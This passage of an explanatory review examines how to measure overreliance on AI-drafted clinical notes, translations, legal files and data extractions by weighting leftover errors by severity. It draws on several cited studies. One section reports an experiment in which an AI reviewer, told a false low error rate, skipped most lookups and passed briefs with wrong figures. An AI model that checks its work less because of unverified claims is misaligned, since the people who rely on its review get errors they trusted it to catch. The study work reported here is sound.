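The same split works for reviewers X and Y if leaving an error uncorrected counts as following the AI. For simplicity, suppose an ideal reviewer could find all 20 errors without any time or effort. Limited to 12 corrections, as many as X made, this reviewer would fix the harmful error, the three functional ones and eight typos, leaving errors worth 8 points. Limited to four, as many as Y made, this reviewer would make the same corrections as Y.

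| | X, by count | X, by weight | Y, by count | Y, by weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total loss | 8 | 44 | 16 | 16 |
| Reliance loss (too few corrections) | 8 | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| Discrimination loss (the wrong corrections) | 0 | 36 | 0 | 0 |

When all errors count equally, X made too few corrections but chose them faultlessly. When errors are weighted by severity, most of X's loss came from correcting typos while more serious errors stayed in the note. Y accepted more of the draft than X did but made better choices about which errors to correct.

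Severity also affects how much reliance is appropriate. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) use the example of an umbrella in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*. Getting caught in the rain without one loses 100 points, and carrying one on a dry day loses 50. If p is the chance of rain, taking the umbrella is better when 100p > 50(1 − p), or when p is above one in three. If both mistakes lost the same number of points, the threshold would be one in two.

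Suppose a harmful error left in a clinic note counts for 25 points, while a cosmetic error or a needless change to a correct line counts for 1. A doctor who can't check a line should then change it if the chance of a harmful error is above 1 in 26, or about 4%, but should leave a possible cosmetic error alone unless it is more likely than not. If the AI scribe is right 90% of the time on both spelling and doses, she should accept its spelling but not its doses. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) has a similar case, in which missing a disease is weighted three times as heavily as a false alarm. One AI adviser built for these weights almost only advised changing negative diagnoses to positive ones.

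Guo and colleagues' distinction changes how to interpret some well-known experiments. Bansal and colleagues had people answer questions from a law-school admission test with AI help, and suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people overrelied on the AI, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from choosing the wrong questions on which to follow the AI. Showing these people where the AI was likely to fail would therefore have helped much more than persuading them to trust it less.

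The two losses also do not always rise and fall together. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people who saw the AI's accuracy had about the same reliance loss as people who saw a heatmap explanation, but less discrimination loss. In another experiment, on predicting re-arrest, people who made their own prediction first had less reliance loss but slightly more discrimination loss.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, a more recent example, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with advice from an AI system that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some people also saw what the system concluded from each source. When the two conclusions agreed, these people followed the advice more, although it was right 75% of the time whether or not the sources agreed. They became no better at telling good advice from bad.

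The framework has limits for reviewing drafts. It assumes a choice between the person's answer and the AI's, but a doctor can rewrite a sentence into something neither had proposed. It also requires knowing what the person would have answered alone. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) gets around this for some of its data by using a control group working without AI to estimate how often people would have disagreed with it. A clinic could similarly have some doctors write notes unaided, but this would show what doctors do on average rather than what a particular reviewer would have written.

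### A simulation in which the measures disagree

A high overreliance rate does not always mean large losses. In *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, Biswas (2026) simulated 400 artificial agents over 100 rounds of tasks. An agent could solve each task alone, accept the AI's answer, or check it first. The overreliance measure already includes a simple severity weight, counting an accepted wrong answer as 1 and an accepted partly correct one as ½. *Regret* is how much an agent's choice loses, on average, compared with the best choice available.

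| Simulated condition | Overreliance | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Good AI, easy tasks | 0.032 | 0.148 |
| Good AI, hard tasks | 0.119 | 0.441 |
| Poor AI, easy tasks | 0.071 | 0.061 |
| Poor AI, hard tasks | 0.280 | 0.167 |

Overreliance was highest with a poor AI on hard tasks, while regret was highest with a good AI on hard tasks. Biswas explains that agents with the poor AI lost less by trusting it because they would also have done badly alone. Agents with the good AI deferred to it so often that they rarely overrode it when their own judgment was better.

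The regret of 0.441 seems large for agents who were right about 84% of the time, which is a reason for some caution about the size of the gap. The simulation shows that the two measures can disagree, but it is less useful for judging where real overreliance does the most harm.

### When leaving an error is sensible

A weighted survival share of zero is easy to achieve by throwing the draft away. The doctor then has to write the note by hand, which takes time and may introduce new errors. A fair measure of reliance has to include both costs:

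- total cost = weight of the draft errors left + weight of the errors added + cost of the reviewer's time

Removing correct content belongs in the second term. If a reviewer deletes a correct penicillin allergy entry, the signed note has a harmful omission that the draft did not have, and the survival share does not count it.

The next table adds two reviewers to X and Y. The times are invented, and one minute of review counts as much as one cosmetic error.

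| Reviewer | Survival share by weight | Draft errors left | Errors added | Minutes | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 79% | 44 | 0 | 6 | 50 |
| Y | 29% | 16 | 0 | 8 | 24 |
| Corrects everything | 0% | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Starts again, forgets the allergy | 0% | 0 | 25 | 20 | 45 |

Y has the lowest total, so leaving the 16 typos was sensible. Correcting them would have removed 16 points but taken another 22 minutes. Correcting everything would be better if a minute counted for less than about 0.73 points. In a letter to ten thousand patients, the typos would do more harm in total, and correcting them would probably be worth the extra 22 minutes.

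Lijo's model gives a similar result. With the same search and repair times as before, looking for a defect that would take an hour to sort out if missed is worthwhile only if more than 10% of drafts have one. If the defect would take 15 minutes or less, looking for it isn't worthwhile even if every draft has one. These thresholds apply to a search for one kind of defect. A doctor who is already reading the note for wrong doses can fix an obvious typo in almost no extra time.

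The answers people substitute for rejected content matter too. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes two hypothetical people, Avery and Blake, who can both tell perfectly when an AI's answer is right. The AI is right 10% of the time, and otherwise they answer for themselves. Avery is right 80% of the time alone and Blake 50%, so they end up with 82% and 55% of answers right. The paper points out that both would have nearly perfect reliance under the usual definition.

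*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) treats wrongly accepting an AI answer as a more serious mistake in health care than wrongly rejecting one, because being conservative is usually safe, while acting on an incorrect answer can lead to a wrong dose. This is a reasonable default for a chatbot that someone can ignore, but a poor rule for editing notes, where deleting a real allergy can do as much harm as accepting an invented drug. Weighting each mistake by its consequences is safer, whichever way the reviewer erred.

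#### Whose time and whose loss

A doctor may spend time checking for errors that would take up someone else's time. Suppose checking the medication list takes one minute and catches a harmful error in one note out of 50. If such an error would take up 200 minutes on average, the check saves four minutes per note. If only 20 of those 200 minutes are the doctor's, the check saves her 0.4 minutes per note, which is less than the minute she spends on it, so she has a selfish reason to skip it.

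Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) show mathematically in *Delegation and Verification under AI* that this difference alone can make AI assistance harmful to an institution. In their model, workers judge the AI correctly but consider only the consequences for themselves. Those who are poor at finding its errors may still prefer to accept its work unchecked, and a better AI can lead more of them to do so. Measuring overreliance only by the consequences for the worker would miss this problem, so a hospital should count the patient's losses too.

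The researchers use one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-rays to show how real data fit their model. The clinician got all 14 possible findings right in 17 cases when working alone and in 15 with AI, and took about 56 seconds less per case with AI. These figures don't show which findings were missed, so we can't tell whether the time saved was worth the lower accuracy. The difference of two cases could also be due to chance.

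*Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) also accounts for the effort of checking, and proves that AI advice can't make an ideal decision-maker's final decisions worse on average if there are only two possible states of the world, such as disease or no disease. A clinic note can be wrong in far more than two ways, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

### An AI reviewer with the wrong error rate

Reviewers can check too little because someone has misinformed them about the quality of the drafts. Lijo tested this by having an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, check AI-drafted briefs that gave the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies. Some drafts had one deliberately wrong figure. The reviewer could look up the correct figures, and nine lookups covered a whole brief.

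Lijo's instructions priced each lookup at 3 minutes and each missed error at 10 hours. A full check therefore cost 27 minutes and was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts had an error. The true rate in this part of the experiment was 30%. The same 40 drafts went to the reviewer under three conditions:

| What Lijo told the reviewer | Accepted briefs with a wrong figure |
|---|---|
| 30% of drafts have an error | 0% |
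| 3% of drafts have an error | 22.5% |
| 3%, but treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified | 17.5% |

Every review included at least one lookup with the true rate, but 29 of the 40 reviews included none with the false rate of 3%. Twelve of the drafts had a wrong figure, and nine of those figures (75%) survived review with the false rate, compared with none with the true rate. Using the time values in the instructions, the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but added 135 minutes for missed errors.

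The warning about unverified claims did not reliably help. In 26 of the 40 reviews with the warning, the model labeled the 3% figure unverified but then looked nothing up.

Across the three conditions, the reviewer corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where it looked up a line that exposed the error. The other 16 wrong figures survived because it never looked up such a line. A clinic with the same problem would need to get its reviewers to check more, since training them to recognise errors would change little.

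Lijo stresses that the experiment provides no direct evidence about people. It tested one model on one kind of document, with the costs written into the model's instructions. Every missed figure had the same cost, so the results don't show whether the reviewer would prioritize the most important figures.

### What the reviewer could have known

Lijo's reviewer let through serious errors, but skipping the check was the cheaper choice if the 3% figure was correct. This illustrates the main objection to weighting by severity, that it may blame reviewers for consequences they could not have foreseen.

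People judge decisions by how they turn out. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) had 692 people rate a physician's decision to go ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated the decision 1.81 when the operation succeeded and 0.45 when it failed, although the odds were the same. People who said outcomes should not count also showed the bias.

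Knowing the outcome also affects how experts grade reasoning. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* (van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues, 2025), 62 supervisors graded trainee doctors in written cases. In one case, the trainee assumed pneumonia without considering a blood clot in the lung. The supervisors gave the same reasoning an average of 6.26 out of 10 when the patients recovered and 5.25 when they came to harm, on either side of the usual Dutch pass mark of 6.

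Severity weights avoid part of this bias because they are based on potential harm, but the grade should also be limited to what someone could have known when the doctor signed. Suppose a note has one wrong digit in the patient's phone number, and a laboratory later fails to reach her about a dangerous result that nobody expected. The error looks harmful in hindsight, but a functional grade is fairer to the reviewer. A wrong methotrexate dose is different because any doctor should know, before checking the draft, that such an error is dangerous.

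Grading potential harm doesn't remove a second kind of hindsight, which is that a reviewer loses points only where the draft turned out to be wrong. Fok and Weld call this outcome-graded reliance and prefer to judge the strategy by whether the AI was expected to do better than the person. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999%, following the AI is sensible even when it turns out to be wrong.

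Both approaches apply to a doctor who skips checking a dose. Suppose a wrong dose carries a penalty of 25 points and checking a dose carries a penalty of 0.25 points.

| Chance that the dose is wrong | Expected cost of skipping the check | Judged by what she could know | Judged in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5 | She should have checked | No loss in 98 notes out of 100, 25 points in each of the others |
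| 0.1% | 0.025 | Skipping was reasonable | No loss in 999 notes out of 1,000, 25 points in the other |

Scoring in hindsight penalizes the second doctor too heavily when she is unlucky. It also tends to penalize the first too lightly, since that doctor takes a bad risk every time and usually gets away with it. Over thousands of notes, luck evens out and the average scores approach 0.5 and 0.025, but a typical audit covers far fewer notes.

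Zero isn't the right target for the overreliance score, even with a large sample. Biswas gives the example of an AI answer that has an 80% chance of being right, a 10% chance of being partly right and a 10% chance of being wrong. If accepting it is the best choice available, the regret is zero, but the expected overreliance score is still 0.15.

Judging reviewers by what they could know has problems. Someone has to estimate how often each kind of line is wrong, and a rate from last year's scribe may no longer apply. A doctor could also excuse herself by never finding out the error rates. She should therefore be judged by the information reasonably available to her, including any audit results the clinic had shared. If the clinic gave her a false error rate, as Lijo did with the AI reviewer, the clinic deserves most of the blame.

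An auditor could have several careful doctors review the same drafts with the same information and time limit. If they leave errors worth 16 severity points on average and a reviewer leaves 44 points, the extra 28 are a fairer measure of overreliance than the full 44. The careful doctors may all miss the same errors, especially omissions, so the auditor should still report the full total for anyone who has to rely on the notes.

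## What changes when residual errors are weighted

Most studies of AI scribes, including those by Asgari and colleagues and Taylor and colleagues, grade drafts rather than the notes doctors sign, so they can't show whether weighting errors by severity changes how well human review appears to work. Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, add that a small error can grow as it spreads through a patient's record when people and software copy, summarise and code the signed note. A few studies grade errors after review, or come close, and report enough numbers to work out the result both by count and by severity.

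### Dictated notes at every stage

The most complete data predate AI scribes. Zhou and colleagues counted the errors in 217 dictated notes at three stages, and two physicians judged which errors were clinically significant. The percentages below are calculated from the study's counts.

| | All errors | Clinically significant errors |
|---|---|---|
| In the software's transcript | 8,161 | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist's edits | 461 | 41 |
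| In the signed note | 328 | 21 |
| Share remaining after the transcriptionist | 5.6% | 8.8% |
| Share of those remaining after the physician | 71% | 51% |
| Share remaining after both | 4.0% | 4.5% |

Over the whole process, weighting errors by severity makes almost no difference to the share that remained. That share was 4.0% of the errors, or 4.3% of the total weight if a significant error counts as 25 and any other error as 1.

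Weighting makes the physicians' step look more effective, because they corrected significant errors more often than other errors. When they signed, 71% of all the errors they had received were still there, but only 51% of the significant ones. The weighted share is 66% if a significant error has a weight of 5, and 58% if it has a weight of 25. The transcriptionists corrected significant errors less often than other errors, perhaps because a wrong word that makes medical sense is harder for them to notice than nonsense. The two patterns roughly cancel out.

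Physicians apparently paid most attention to medications. Between the transcriptionist's version and the signed version, medication errors fell from 15 to 6. Errors in diagnoses fell only from 21 to 18, and errors in physical examinations stayed at 15.

Leaving half of the significant errors is still a poor result. When transcriptionists couldn't make out a word, they left a blank surrounded by question marks for the physician to fill in. Sixteen signed notes still had such blanks, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant. These blanks are hard to miss, so some physicians probably signed without reading.

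The type of note also matters less once severity comes in:

| Type of note | All errors left at signature | Significant errors left at signature |
|---|---|---|
| Discharge summaries | 163 of 195 (84%) | 6 of 13 (46%) |
| Operative notes | 112 of 138 (81%) | 6 of 11 (55%) |
| Office notes | 53 of 128 (41%) | 9 of 17 (53%) |

Counting only significant errors gives no sign that physicians reviewed office notes more carefully than the other two types, although the count of all errors suggests they reviewed them far more carefully. A hospital that used the first column to decide where to retrain its doctors would leave out office notes, which had a higher number of significant errors when signed than either of the other types. The numbers in the last column are small, though, and one more error in the operative notes would change their share by nine percentage points.

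All these shares may be too high, because physicians may have introduced some of the errors in the signed notes while editing. They added information to 59 notes and deleted information from 37. If 3 of the 21 significant errors in the signed notes were new, the physicians left 18 of the original 41, or 44%. Some new errors may also be missing from the totals, because the reference was the recording, which can't show whether something the physician typed in afterwards was true.

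The counts of minor errors are less certain than the other counts. In a sample of 33 notes, each of the two annotators missed about 22% of the errors the other found. Of the errors only one annotator found, 80% were minor changes to ordinary English words. The two physicians agreed on clinical significance 85.7% of the time.

### Why counting notes gives another answer

Zhou and colleagues also reported that, from transcript to signature, the share of notes with any error fell from 96.3% to 42.4%, and the share with a significant error fell from 63.6% to 7.8%. They concluded that human review affects significant errors more. But about 4% of errors remained, both overall and among significant errors.

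The difference comes from counting notes instead of errors. A note counts as clean only when every error is gone, and the affected transcripts had an average of 39 errors but only 3.4 significant ones. Suppose each error has a 4% chance of remaining, independently of the others. A note that starts with 39 errors has an 80% chance of keeping at least one, while a note that starts with 3.4 has a 13% chance. This gap could therefore appear even if reviewers were equally good at removing both kinds of error.

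The actual figures were 44% and 12%. The 44% figure is well below 80% because the remaining errors were clustered, with 328 of them in just 92 notes.

Which unit to use depends on the question. A patient who wants to know whether her record is safe should look at the 7.8%, or about one signed note in 13. Someone judging the reviewers should look at the share of errors they removed.

*For the record* (2026), a review of speech technology in clinical documentation, describes human review as reducing clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Those percentages are shares of notes with such errors. A reader who took them as a change in the number of errors would infer a fall of 88%, but the number fell by 96%.

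### Which drafts clinicians use

Clinicians can also control errors by choosing which drafts to use. At Stanford Health Care, an AI system drafts replies to patients' online portal messages, and the clinician can use the draft or write a new reply. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, compared the drafts that clinicians used with those they discarded. The 132 used drafts had 36 errors (0.27 per draft), and the 1,438 discarded drafts had 989 (0.69 per draft).

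By count, the clinicians chose well. The types of error are less reassuring:

| Type of error | Frequency in used drafts compared with discarded ones, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Incomplete answer to the patient's question | −8.0 |
| Lack of empathy | −4.0 |
| Wrong patient's data | −2.4 |
| Wrong name in the greeting | −2.3 |
| Failure to escalate care | +1.1 |
| Wrong clinical guideline or standard of care | +0.9 |
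| No advice on when to seek further help | +0.4 |
| Other possible diagnoses left out | +0.3 |

Chen and colleagues had expected this pattern. A clinician will throw away a draft with the wrong name at the top, but a fluent reply that fails to send the patient to hospital shows no obvious sign of its error.

Whether weighting would reverse the overall result depends on which errors count as serious. If the differences are shares of drafts, the last four types add up to 0.027 more errors per used draft, and all other types add up to about 0.44 fewer. If only those four types count as serious, the break-even weight is about 16, so at a weight of 25 the used drafts would look worse than the discarded ones. Giving a patient someone else's medical data is surely serious too, and including that type raises the break-even weight to about 140, so the used drafts would look better at a weight of 25.

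These calculations are also based on very few errors. In 132 drafts, 1.1 percentage points is one or two drafts. If the differences are shares of errors rather than of drafts, a used draft was probably less likely than a discarded one to miss an escalation, because used drafts had far fewer errors of every kind.

The error labels are also unreliable. An AI system assigned them after seeing up to five similar messages and the clinicians' replies. When a physician labelled 100 of the drafts, the system found 58% of the specific errors the physician found, and only 44% of the system's labels matched the physician's. The system also labelled the drafts, not the replies that patients received, so a clinician may have added the missing escalation before sending. This study is weak evidence that obvious flaws put clinicians off while subtle omissions get through, though the idea is plausible.

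### Good advice that physicians left out

Weighting can also be used to measure underreliance. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a test from questions that doctors had sent electronically to specialists. The version of July 2026 has 100 cases, 1,000 variants of them, and 4,249 actions that a doctor might take. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9:

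| Rating | Meaning | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 9 or 1 | Severe harm if the doctor leaves it out (9) or does it (1) | 24 |
| 8 or 2 | The same, with moderate harm | 8 |
| 7 or 3 | The same, with mild harm | 1 |
| 4 to 6 | Uncertain | ⅓ |

An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe; otherwise it drops one grade. Wu and colleagues, like Freitag and colleagues, chose weights that kept the ranking of systems stable, so the weights aren't evidence that one severe harm is as bad as 24 mild ones.

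The score combines two weighted shares. *Precision* is the share of the recommended actions that were appropriate, and *recall* is the share of the appropriate actions that the plan included:

- score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a case has four appropriate actions: an urgent referral (weighted 24), a change of dose (8) and two pieces of advice (1 each). One doctor's plan includes everything except the referral, and another's includes only the referral. Neither recommends anything inappropriate, so both have 100% precision. The first doctor's recall is 75% by count but 29% by weight, while the second's is 25% by count but 71% by weight. Weighting therefore lowers the first doctor's score from 0.86 to 0.45 and raises the second's from 0.40 to 0.83.

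The AI systems in the main analysis made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors.

That share may be somewhat inflated. An AI grader compared each answer with the list of actions and often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions also concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might handle without being told. However, the grader agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another (kappa 0.80 and 0.78).

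Wu and colleagues then ran a randomized study of 101 physicians. Each wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with access to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. Access to AI improved the weighted scores, but physicians who used it still did worse than leading AI systems working alone.

One reason is that the physicians often left out valuable recommendations from the assistant. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did, and higher than the assistant did, evidently because they had thought of useful things it had missed. Most of the conversations were short, averaging 1.8 messages from the physician, and longer ones weren't associated with better plans.

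The standard overreliance rate would not capture this, because a physician who ignores the assistant can't follow any of its bad advice. Her rate is zero even if she ignores an urgent referral. In the example above, leaving out the referral cuts the weighted recall from 100% to 29%.

The combined plan is an upper limit that is unrealistic to aim for in practice, because a doctor must choose which of twenty sensible actions the patient can manage. The study scored only written plans. Its cases came from outpatient care and tended to be puzzling rather than urgent, so the balance between missing and harmful actions could differ in a hospital ward.

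### Post-edited translation

Translators have long corrected machine drafts, a job they call post-editing. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, compared two groups who corrected the same 24 French machine translations of English research abstracts. One group was made up of researchers in language technology, the abstracts' field, and the other of translators, linguists and translation students. The annotators weighted errors by severity, using the MQM weights of 0, 1, 5 and 25.

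| | Researchers | Translators |
|---|---|---|
| Draft errors corrected | 255 | 194 |
| Draft errors left or badly corrected | 98 | 164 |
| New errors | 33 | 26 |
| Errors in the accepted translations | 131 | 190 |
| Survival share by count | 28% | 46% |
| Weighted penalty per 100 words (38.3 in the drafts) | 12.8 | 22.1 |

The researchers did better than the translators whether or not errors were weighted by severity. They added slightly more errors but left far fewer. Weighting widened the gap. The translators left 1.45 times as many errors as the researchers, but their weighted penalty was 1.73 times as high. Weighting had the same effect for security weaknesses in merged AI-written code.

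However, all the critical errors came from one text edited by one translator. In an abstract of average length, each critical error adds about 0.7 points to the group's average penalty. Five critical errors would account for all of the widening in the gap between the groups, though it would take about 13 to account for the whole gap. The safest conclusion is that the researchers left fewer errors, and that the extra gap in severity may come from one translator's unusually poor work on one text. The researchers also had an advantage, because Minder and colleagues had encouraged them to edit translations of their own papers.

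Review changed the ranking of the translation systems too. DeepL produced the best drafts by weighted score, but the best accepted translations started as Systran drafts. Those accepted translations averaged 89.7 out of 100, compared with 84.5 for the ones that started as DeepL drafts. A company that chose a system by its drafts alone could end up with worse translations after editing.

After editing, COMET, an automatic quality measure without severity grades, rose by less than one point, while the weighted scores rose by 26 points for the researchers and 16 for the translators. This difference came from having people look for errors, not from the weights, because the unweighted error count also fell, by 63% for the researchers and 47% for the translators.

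### When an average hides the critical errors

In a larger translation experiment, counting only the severe errors led to a different conclusion than the overall score did. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had 24 professionals edit machine translations into Italian or Dutch. Some saw highlights on words that were probably wrong, and others saw plain text. The researchers had also planted 13 critical errors, such as deleting the "no" from "no significant differences".

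The highlights made little difference to the overall quality of the edited text, which other translators scored from 0 to 100. But the editors who saw highlights corrected 16% to 20% more of the planted errors. Most editors said the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, so anyone relying on the editors' opinions or the quality scores would have missed this improvement.

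The overall score barely moved because so few errors were involved. The editors worked on 325 segments, and 16% to 20% of 13 errors is two or three at most. If correcting a critical error raises a segment's score by 60 points, two more corrections raise the average by less than 0.4 points. For a medical text, those two corrections could easily be the most important result of the experiment.

Planted errors may be less serious than the researchers intended. In *RadMatch* (2026), four radiologists graded the errors in radiology reports containing planted mistakes that were all meant to be clinically significant. They judged 71% of the invented findings insignificant, since an extra finding is often benign. An experiment that assumed every planted error was serious would have exaggerated the danger of missing one.

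In the same data, weighting errors by severity can reverse whether abdominal or chest reports rank as worse, although nobody had reviewed and corrected these reports. The radiologists logged 841 errors in abdominal reports and 741 in chest reports, but 198 of the abdominal errors were significant, compared with 262 of the chest errors. Assuming equal numbers of each kind of report, the chest reports are worse if a significant error counts more than about 2.6 times as much as an insignificant one.

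### Court files and research data

In some studies, weighting changes nothing important. When someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, an American court can give the creditor a *default judgment* after checking the paperwork. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, had 66 law students check such cases from Los Angeles. Half the reviews used an AI assistant that judged each legal requirement and cited the evidence. This task is closer to checking advice than to editing a draft, but the researchers sorted the defects into three useful grades.

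| What the defect should lead to | Defects | Missed without AI | Missed with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting the request | 11 | 3 | 2 |
| Reducing the amount | 18 | 7 | 1 |
| Asking the creditor to amend the papers | 44 | 6 | 5 |
| Total | 73 | 16 (22%) | 8 (11%) |
| Share missed by weight (25, 5 and 1) | | 28% | 15% |

The numbers of missed defects are calculated from the published rates. Students with the assistant missed fewer defects of every grade, so they do better under any positive weights. They also worked about 26% faster and wrongly rejected fewer valid cases in two of the three grades.

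The weighted result gives little reason for confidence about the worst defects. Students with the assistant missed eight fewer defects overall, with six fewer in the middle grade but only one fewer in the top grade. For one requirement in that grade, proof of who had owned the debt, both groups caught half of the six defects. Two other requirements had no defects in the cases the students saw, so the experiment can't show whether the assistant helps people notice when those requirements aren't met.

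Worledge and colleagues also looked for overreliance by counting the cases in which students followed a wrong recommendation on a requirement that students without AI had judged correctly. They found a few such cases for most requirements, but the students caught the majority of the assistant's mistakes. This count weights every requirement equally, so accepting a debt too old to collect counts the same as accepting an unproven address.

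Without AI, the court itself did worse than either group. It granted all 92 requests in a random sample, including six with defects that should have led to rejection. Court attorneys spend an average of about four minutes on a case, while the students had up to ten minutes and a checklist, so the difference reflects working conditions more than skill.

Weighting errors by severity also barely changes the result for data extraction, in which someone copies the relevant data out of each study so that researchers can combine the findings. *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared the usual human-only method with one in which Claude extracted the data and a person checked them. The test covered 9,341 items from 63 studies.

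| | AI with human check | Humans only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect items | 9.0% | 11.0% | 18% fewer |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% | 7% fewer |
| Weighted errors per 100 items, major errors at 5 | 19.0 | 21.8 | 13% lower |
| Weighted errors per 100 items, major errors at 25 | 69.0 | 75.8 | 9% lower |

The AI-assisted method has a lower weighted error rate at any weight, but its advantage shrinks as major errors count for more. Gartlehner and colleagues describe the risk of major errors as similar for the two methods, which is fair given rates of 2.5% and 2.7%. The models tested, Claude 2.1 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now several generations old, so current error rates may well be lower. For a team choosing between the two methods as tested, the main reason to use AI is the median saving of 41 minutes per study, not fewer major errors.
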